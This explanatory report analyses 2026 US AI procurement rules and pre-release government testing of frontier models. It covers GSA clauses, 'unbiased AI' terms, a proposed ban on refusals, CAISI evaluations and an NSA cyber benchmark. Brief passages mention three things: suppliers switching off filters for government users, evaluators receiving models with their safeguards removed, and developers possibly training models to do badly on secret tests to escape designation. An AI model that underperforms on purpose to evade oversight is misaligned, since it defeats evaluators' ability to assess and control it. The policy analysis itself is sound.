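On March 6, 2026, a week after the bans on Anthropic, the GSA published a draft contract clause that would have let agencies use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". In January, Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to put a similar term in all its contracts for AI services. The GSA wanted its clause in its standard contracts, which agencies across the government use to order software.

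The EFF, a digital rights group, thought the GSA was trying to prevent another dispute like Anthropic's. The timing only partly supports this, because the GSA had circulated a first version of the terms in January, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026). Unlike Anthropic, the GSA's suppliers could comment on the terms before they took effect, and the GSA dropped several of the harshest within months.

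### The March draft and the June proposal

The first text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all kinds of AI. On June 17 the agency replaced it with a proposal limited to large language models, which generate text in response to prompts. It published the proposal in the Federal Register as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and asked for comments by August 3.

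| Term | March 6 draft | June 17 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, except for common products and incidental uses |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and work defined in the contract or order |
| American-made systems | Only AI developed and produced in the US, with no foreign components | As much use as possible of models that US companies run, free of foreign control; incidental foreign components allowed |
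| Data handling | No training on government data; human review only where strictly necessary | The same ban on training, plus technical controls that stop staff from seeing the data |
| Disclosure | All AI systems used, within 30 days of award | All models and the companies behind them, within 120 days of starting work if the contract sets no date; source code, model weights and trade secrets exempt |
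| Supplier's liability | The cost of decommissioning the system if the agency ends the contract over "unbiased AI" violations | The same cost, but only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem, and with a cap |
| Model developers and other suppliers | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate flow-down clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers |

The contracting officer would set the liability cap as a percentage of the contract's value. On a $5 million contract with a 20% cap, for example, the supplier would owe at most $1 million. The March draft did not cap the supplier's liability.

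The March draft was more flexible in one respect, because an agency and a supplier placing an order could agree to change the paragraphs on licensing, data, portability and model updates. A developer whose model an agency badly wanted could therefore have negotiated the removal of the lawful-purpose licence, but not of the ban on foreign AI or the "unbiased AI" terms. The June proposal removed this option, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* notes that even the March draft was a change of policy, since the GSA had tried for about a decade to match commercial software terms where the law allowed it.

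Another sentence in the March draft said that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of its supplier's discretionary policies. Lawyers disagree about whether the June version kept this ban. Jenner & Block says it was removed, while Letson and colleagues list it among the terms that stayed. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) lists three rights that the June licence would give the government. The March licence had four, and Venable's list omits the one that contained the ban. This suggests that Jenner & Block is right, unless Venable's list is incomplete.

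### Who objected

Companies complained about the March draft's broad scope, unlimited licence and ban on foreign components, which covered even open-source software and published research. They also disliked the GSA's informal way of making the rule.

Civil society groups were more worried about how agencies would use the models. EFF and three other organisations told the GSA that officials could exploit gaps in the law to conduct surveillance under the lawful-purpose licence. They also thought the ban on refusals would force companies to disable their guardrails. Since both industry and civil society opposed the licence, its removal doesn't show which of them persuaded the GSA.

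In August the civil society coalition said the draft had improved substantially but asked the GSA to remove the "unbiased AI" requirements, which it considered ill-defined (EPIC, 2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the large technology companies that objected to the same requirements and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

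Many smaller contractors faced a different problem, because they sell services built on someone else's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such a contractor can't guarantee that the model is neutral or stop the developer's staff from reading data. The contractor also might not be able to find out within 30 days whether the developer had adapted the model to foreign law. The coalition asked the GSA not to hold contractors liable when a developer refused to cooperate. It also objected that the government would own a model's outputs even when they drew on the contractor's own material.

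Under CMMC, large contractors imposed security requirements on small suppliers that needed their orders. With language models, a small contractor may have to impose the government's terms on a much larger developer. A developer that takes in $17 billion a quarter can turn down a $2 million order over those terms and lose almost nothing, but the contractor may then be unable to fulfil its own contract.

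### The clause that took effect in October

The GSA issued a third version on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes this version as a *class deviation*, despite the article's title. A class deviation lets an agency depart from the standard regulation without completing formal rulemaking. The clause applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The GSA had not issued a final rule by late November, but it has promised formal rulemaking with another round of comments.

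The clause now applies only if the government is buying a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and directly receives or produces government data. A contractor's own back-office use is generally exempt. The contractor must use "best efforts" to check its subcontractors, and can rely partly on their written assurances. But Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that the contractor may still be responsible for a model it doesn't control.

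The GSA also made an exception for open models, though perhaps a narrower one than industry wanted. Contractors don't have to pass on the rules about foreign origin and ownership for a "fully open model", which must have public training data, code and weights. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause defines models with only their weights public as a separate category. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, had specifically asked for relief for the developers of such models, and it's not clear that those developers got it.

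The GSA replaced most of the "unbiased AI" wording with a duty to make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It kept the rule that the clause overrides a supplier's conflicting commercial terms. If the June limits on the licence remain, that rule matters less for a developer's restrictions on use than it would have in March, because the government would no longer claim a right to every lawful use. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found some earlier commenters relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

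### The "unbiased AI" requirements

The neutrality terms came from "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. It told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) lists these as "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

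According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the order lets developers build in partisan judgments if a user asks for them or can readily see them. A developer could therefore argue that it complied by telling users about a slant. The GSA's March draft left out this exception, so it was stricter on this point than the order it was based on.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave agencies instructions for carrying out the order in memorandum M-26-04, dated December 11, 2025. Under the memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), every new solicitation or order for a language model must include contract terms on both principles. Agencies should also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend them. They had until March 11,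 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The rules for buying commercial products normally limit such special terms, but they allow terms that an executive order requires.

The Department of Energy acted on May 8, about two months after the deadline. Its *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) set a mandatory policy for the department's contracting officers, including those at the agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

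The Pentagon followed on October 20 with three templates. One helps the office buying a model decide what information to request, another lists what bidders should submit, and the third supplies contract language. Officials can adapt all three to the risk of each purchase. They may ask for a supplier's acceptable use policy and documentation, and for some systems they may also ask for details of training, testing and content moderation.

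If the department thinks a model's output has broken the principles, it can send the contractor a written notice. The contractor then has 15 business days to respond, MeriTalk reports. That gives the contractor three weeks to ask the developer what happened, try to reproduce the answer and decide whether it was biased or simply wrong. A supplier could probably change the model's standing instructions in that time, but it could hardly retrain a large model.

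The Pentagon issued its templates three weeks after the GSA softened its own clause. M-26-04 still applies to other agencies too, and will until December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence*. An agency that orders a model through a GSA contract may therefore have to add neutrality terms itself, so suppliers could still face those terms in individual orders even though the GSA dropped them from its clause.

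### How a "material" term creates a penalty

The Pentagon's guidance treats compliance with the principles as a material requirement. Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, a blog post by a company that sells AI monitoring software, says M-26-04 makes compliance material to a supplier's eligibility and payment.

A material term is one important enough to affect whether the government would pay. Breaking one usually gives an agency grounds to end the contract, whereas a minor breach may only entitle it to a correction or a lower price. A supplier that knowingly breaks a material term and then sends an invoice may also violate the False Claims Act, even if every figure on the invoice is correct. The government used the same law to reach its cybersecurity settlements with defense contractors.

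Suppose an agency pays $10 million for a model. If a violation makes the model worth $1 million less, the supplier could owe up to $3 million, plus penalties. If the violation makes the model worthless, the damages could reach $30 million, three times a full refund.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2016, in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, that calling a contract term material is relevant but does not settle whether it is. If the government knows about a violation and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the term wasn't material. An agency that found biased answers and kept using the model would therefore weaken its own case.

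The supplier must also have known about the violation or recklessly ignored it, which would be hard to prove from a few odd answers. The Pentagon's written notice could help, because a supplier that receives one can no longer claim it didn't know. The government would probably find it easier still to prove that a supplier had lied in its documents, for example by claiming to have run tests it never ran. Careless paperwork may therefore put suppliers at greater risk than an occasional biased answer.

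### What it would take to comply

The data safeguards probably require the most engineering. The June proposal called for access controls and encryption to keep the supplier's staff from reading government data, and for logs that record processing but not the data itself. A developer that already sells a private service to banks or hospitals may have many of these safeguards. Others might have to build a separate service for the government, though it could run the same model.

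An agency can inspect access controls and logs, but it is much harder to tell whether a developer has trained a later model on the agency's data. Enforcing a ban on such training therefore depends largely on the developer's own records and on whistleblowers.

Keeping staff away from the data also makes it harder for a developer to detect misuse. If someone stole an official's password and used a model to plan a cyberattack, automated filters might flag the exchange, but the developer's staff could not routinely read it to investigate. Anthropic had already accepted a similar limit with Claude Gov. The agency gets better confidentiality but has to do more of the monitoring itself.

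The October clause also requires a model that works in several steps to provide a summary of the steps it records. Many business customers would find these summaries useful, so a developer could offer them to everyone and recover some of the cost. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. An agency can easily check that it received a summary, but may not be able to tell whether the summary leaves out something important.

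Disclosures are cheaper to produce, but contractors have to repeat them. The June proposal required a contractor to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes, and to report within seven days of finding that a change had increased bias or weakened safety guardrails. A contractor with 50 covered orders and one material change a month would send 600 notices a year, most of them copies. Before replacing a model, the contractor also had to let the agency try the new one alongside the old, which uses extra computing capacity. None of these requirements calls for a separate government version of the model.

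Both drafts let the government run its own automated tests on a live system at any time. If an agency ran the same tests every week, it could often spot a change that the supplier hadn't announced, even if it couldn't tell whether the change was harmful.

Limits on a developer's own policies are the hardest to classify by cost. The March ban on refusals looks inexpensive to comply with because, under its terms, suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A supplier could have created a separate configuration of the same model for government users, with some usage rules dropped and filters switched off. An agency could then count refusals by sending test prompts, but it could not easily tell why the model had refused. The draft also didn't specify what to do about refusals that a developer had deliberately trained into the model.

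Neutrality is harder to achieve and to test. A supplier can change a model's standing instructions for government users within days, but if the bias comes from training, the developer may have to retrain the model for everyone or maintain two versions. The GSA also wanted to keep its tests secret, which would stop developers from preparing a model just to pass them but leave suppliers unsure what counted as a failure. The March draft set no pass mark, so a supplier and an agency might disagree about whether 20 answers that seemed biased out of 10,000 were an excellent result or a violation. Reviewers with different political views might also disagree about which answers were biased.

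### Whether the clauses are worth the trouble

The data terms are the easiest to defend. Agencies put personal records and unpublished plans into these systems, and Tillipman had warned that ordinary commercial terms protect such data poorly. A standard clause also saves each agency from negotiating these terms itself, often without anyone who knows much about AI.

The GSA also has good reasons to ask for continuity, since an agency that builds a benefits service around one model needs time to test a replacement. The March draft also required suppliers to let agencies export their data in open formats, which would make switching to a competitor cheaper when a contract came up for renewal.

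There is also a reasonable case for neutrality, because officials serve people of every political persuasion and may not notice when a model's summary of a disputed policy is one-sided. But how terms such as "ideological dogma" apply depends largely on who judges the answer. A cautious supplier might therefore make its model avoid controversial subjects, even when an official needs a clear account of the evidence.

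Vague wording is also a problem in the ordinary commercial terms, because a company that can't tell whether a clause applies may charge more to cover the risk or leave the government market. Venable noted that the June proposal didn't define when a model had "processed" government data or when its use was "incidental". The October clause partly fixes this.

The effect on safety work is harder to judge. The March draft required suppliers to report weaker guardrails but forbade some of the policies that guardrails enforce. It also made suppliers pay decommissioning costs if they violated the neutrality principles, but not if their model gave dangerous advice. Other remedies might cover dangerous advice, but a supplier with a limited budget would have had an extra reason to spend it on political neutrality first.

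## Early government access to frontier models, 2024 to 2026

The US government has asked frontier developers to let officials test new models before anyone else can use them. No contract requires this, and developers may legally refuse. But the government is also a customer, and in June 2026 it interrupted the commercial sale of two models.

### The testing agreements

In August 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute announced agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within NIST, has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI entered testing agreements with CAISI on May 5, 2026.

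Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test a model before and after its release. Developers often supply a version with some or all of its safeguards removed, because evaluators can't measure how well a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to help with one. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, or about two a month since the first agreements.

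NIST's announcement doesn't mention payment by either side. CAISI does the testing, so public money presumably covers its evaluators' time, while the developer prepares the special version and answers questions about it. The developer also gets advice from people who may know about threats it doesn't. A company that was going to test for dangerous capabilities anyway could reasonably see this as a good deal.

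### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* links the order to these findings and to other increasingly capable models. It also reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made government review mandatory.

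By May the draft order was voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Companies reportedly worried that a long review would delay their products or prevent them from sharing models with allied countries that ran their own tests. The Washington Times (2026) lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and former White House AI adviser David Sacks among the reported opponents, and OpenAI as a supporter. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start.

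President Trump signed a revised version on June 2, and the text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works like this:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting other security and technology officials. If it does, it is a *covered frontier model*. A developer can ask for a decision while the model is still under development.
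3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

The 30 days therefore end with a limited release, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) points out. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

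Under the order, this process does not authorise a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. But the order gives developers no rights they could enforce in court. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", and the NSA director does not have to wait for a developer's request before designating a model.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet the definition.

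Involving the NSA makes sense because it has access to classified information about cyber threats. Keeping the test questions secret also makes sense, since developers could otherwise train a model to do badly on them and escape the designation. Secrecy about the threshold is harder to defend. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified. With a public threshold, a developer could work out whether the rules applied to it.

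In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) proposes that CAISI publish the standard, accredited outsiders do much of the testing, and the NSA contribute a confidential annex on threats. But a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect.

### The framework since August

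The administration had finished the voluntary framework by August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, officials presented it at the White House to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that officials had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and who had seen it.

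Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people familiar with the briefing. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Developers should submit a model when it is almost ready to launch. The model then stays in a high-security environment where officials log all access, and the developer's employees would reportedly have only limited use of it. Officials from several agencies carry out the review.

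Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, seem to be exempt. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials were thinking of adding them. The exemption spares their developers a possible delay, though some fear that customers will prefer closed models the government has reviewed. It also applies to the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, because a developer can switch off a closed model if a problem appears after release but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

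The order doesn't require officials to announce which models they have designated, so outsiders can't reliably tell how many models have been reviewed or whether a developer has declined a review.

### What early access costs a developer

The order provides no money for developers who take part. The only cost it assigns is that of publishing the order in the Federal Register, which the Department of War pays.

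| Cost | What the developer provides or risks | Figure in the order or CAISI's announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Engineers who prepare the model, arrange secure access and answer questions | None |
| Computing | Capacity to run the model for the evaluators, if they use the developer's machines | None |
| Delay | A later release to partners and the public | Up to 30 days before partners get the model; no limit on the partner stage |
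| Disclosure | Access to an unreleased model, sometimes without its safeguards, and the risk of a leak | None |

The order promises protection for confidential information and intellectual property. But Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order leaves the details to officials, including how to protect model weights and trade secrets.

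Delay is probably the largest cost to the developer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion of sales a quarter, or about $11 million a day. Holding it back for 14 days would cost about $154 million in sales, 30 days $330 million, and 90 days nearly $1 billion, though customers who have to wait may still buy later. This helps explain why companies fought over the length of the review and worried less about lending the government a few engineers.

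A review need not delay a release if it runs alongside the developer's own final tests. A delay is more likely when officials ask for a model that is almost ready to launch, though they may have good reason to, since an earlier version might behave differently from the one the public gets. Limits on the developer's employees would make the delay worse, because the company could not freely use those weeks for its own safety tests or research.

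The partner stage further delays public release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent about two weeks in a limited preview in June and July 2026, before the framework existed. A preview of that length after a full 30-day review would keep a model from the public for more than six weeks.

### How purchasing could make early access compulsory

Tillipman argues that the government can make participation compulsory without issuing licences by writing it into its terms for buying AI, and she describes three ways to do this.

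Congress could require participation by statute. The president could order it, and the budget office and individual agencies would then turn the order into contract terms, as they did with the "unbiased AI" principles. An agency could also act informally, without a new statute or regulation. It could give credit for participation when it compares bids, or consider participation when deciding whether a company is responsible enough to receive a contract. A main contractor could also demand participation from the developer whose model it uses.

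An agency can make such a condition a *floor*, which a bidder must meet to be eligible, or a *discriminator*, which improves a bidder's score without being required. In a hypothetical competition, one developer's product scores 86 points and another's scores 84. If the agency gives 5 points for taking part in the government's review, and only the second developer has taken part, the second developer wins with 89. The loser then has a strong reason to take part next time. Once every serious bidder takes part, the agency can turn the discriminator into a floor with little objection.

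Agencies have their own reasons to want developers to go through government review. Few purchasing offices can test a model's hacking ability, and no official wants to have chosen a model that later causes a major cyber incident. The label "covered frontier model" is a warning about what a model can do and does not mean that the government considers it safe. Even so, an official who has to defend a purchase could point out that the developer went through the review. In March 2026 CAISI also agreed to help the GSA evaluate models for USAi, the platform on which agencies try out and adopt AI.

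Within days of the June order, the president issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts on which the company is a subcontractor, so a developer that sells to the Pentagon only through other firms could also lose business. Tillipman uses the memorandum to show how presidential policy affects contracts, but she doesn't claim that refusing an early review would count as inconsistent conduct.

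### Accessibility and cloud security as precedents

Tillipman cites Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use, as the precedent for the statutory route. Companies seeking federal business had to document how their products met the standard. Other public bodies and large companies began asking for the same documents, and vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into one product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions. Carmakers had faced a similar choice when the GSA asked for padded dashboards.

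This supports her claim that a purchasing rule can change what everyone buys, although she doesn't separate the effect of Section 508 from that of other pressures, such as disability lawsuits. Section 508 is a weaker guide to early access, because software companies can read the accessibility standard and build products that meet it, while AI developers can't read the classified threshold. The most direct way to stay below that threshold would be to make a less capable model.

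A software company that disliked Section 508 could have made an accessible version for the government and kept selling the old one to everyone else. An AI developer can't provide early access through a separate government version, because the government gets a model first only if everyone else waits. The main cost of selling to the government on these terms is therefore a delay in commercial sales, which are worth far more to the largest developers than government sales.

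FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is closer to what Tillipman predicts. It began as guidance from the budget office on how agencies should authorize cloud services. Companies soon needed an authorization in practice to sell these services to the government, and Congress later wrote the program into law. Agencies accepted it because each would otherwise have had to repeat a difficult security analysis, and Tillipman expects them to accept a central review of AI models for the same reason.

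But FedRAMP controls only what federal agencies use. A cloud company without an authorization can still sell a new service to private customers immediately. The program is good evidence that a voluntary framework can become a requirement for selling to federal agencies, but much weaker evidence that one can control commercial releases. Tillipman also cites CMMC, the certification for defense contractors, but the Pentagon partly rolled it back a few weeks after her article appeared by suspending its outside assessments.

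### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its terms. Each company would:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack into systems
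- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers more dangers than the June order, and its controls continue after a model's release. The government has a smaller part in it, because the auditors report to the company's board.

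The companies also hire and pay the auditors, just as defense suppliers pay their own assessors under CMMC. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient, and the signatories left the standards to be settled in later meetings among themselves. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use independent evaluators. They therefore gave up little by signing. The administration may have changed its position more than the two companies did, since its officials had earlier distrusted many of the groups best able to do such work.

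Nothing in the accord is legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A company that falsely told customers or investors it was complying might still break laws against deception, but a company could avoid that risk by admitting it had stopped complying.

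On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders include Emil Michael, who had conducted the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. They have 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the companies' meetings on common standards could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

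Officials and the companies set deadlines at a meeting on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies made a softer promise about board oversight, saying they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

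The accord doesn't make federal sales depend on any of this. An agency could still ask bidders for an auditor's report through Tillipman's informal route. The signatories also accepted that turning the steps into law over time may make sense.

### Export controls and the reasons for complying

The strongest objection to Tillipman's argument is that a developer can give up its federal sales. Government contracts bring in less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue, or at most $340 million in the third quarter of 2026. In the invented example above, a single 30-day delay costs $330 million in sales. A developer that lost that much on each of several major releases a year might well decide that the government was not worth having as a customer.

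Tillipman answers that the large developers all want more government business than they have now, so today's revenue understates what they could lose. She adds that agencies can reach them through contractors that build on their models. Both points are fair, and the second makes the 2% figure a poor measure of a developer's exposure. But she also relies on the supply chain risk designation that followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which threatened the company with much more than the loss of a sale.

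The government also has powers over companies that don't sell to it. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order saying it created no licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off its Mythos and Fable models for every customer. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy.

Refusing to sell to the government would not have protected Anthropic from the shutdown, which lasted nineteen days, or 5.2% of a year. If the two models had accounted for 40% of Anthropic's revenue, and their users had bought nothing else from the company in the meantime, the shutdown would have cost it about 2.1% of a year's revenue, more than all its direct government contracts bring in. The 40% is invented, and many users probably switched to Anthropic's other models, but the calculation also leaves out customers who left for a competitor and stayed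 there.

On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested the limited launch, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open one. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The Center for American Progress, a policy group opposed to the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, and that the export controls now threaten every developer asked to wait. The group accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the president can decide in secret which models the public may use. It wants Congress to set rules for temporary restrictions and let companies challenge them in court. Juan Londoño of the Cato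 Institute, which favors limited government, similarly warned that officials could use the order itself against companies in conflict with the administration.

The timing only partly fits this explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to government testing in August 2024, long before the designation or the export controls. Within days of the June order's signing, and before the Commerce Department acted, OpenAI promised to follow it. OpenAI had reportedly supported the version with a 90-day review. Anthropic also praised the order, although it was suing the government at the time. Both companies could expect to help write the details, and a working voluntary system is a useful argument against a compulsory one. They may also have thought the testing was worthwhile. Anthropic had already given Mythos to selected partners first, through its own early-access program.

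The threat of a penalty seems to better explain why OpenAI delayed a launch it was ready to make. By late June, the possible loss of federal contracts mattered little compared with the chance of an order that could take its newest model off the market. OpenAI has not said that it feared such an order, and GPT-5.6 may have had cyber capabilities that justified some caution. The same request to a developer with no federal business, direct or through other companies, would be a clearer test.
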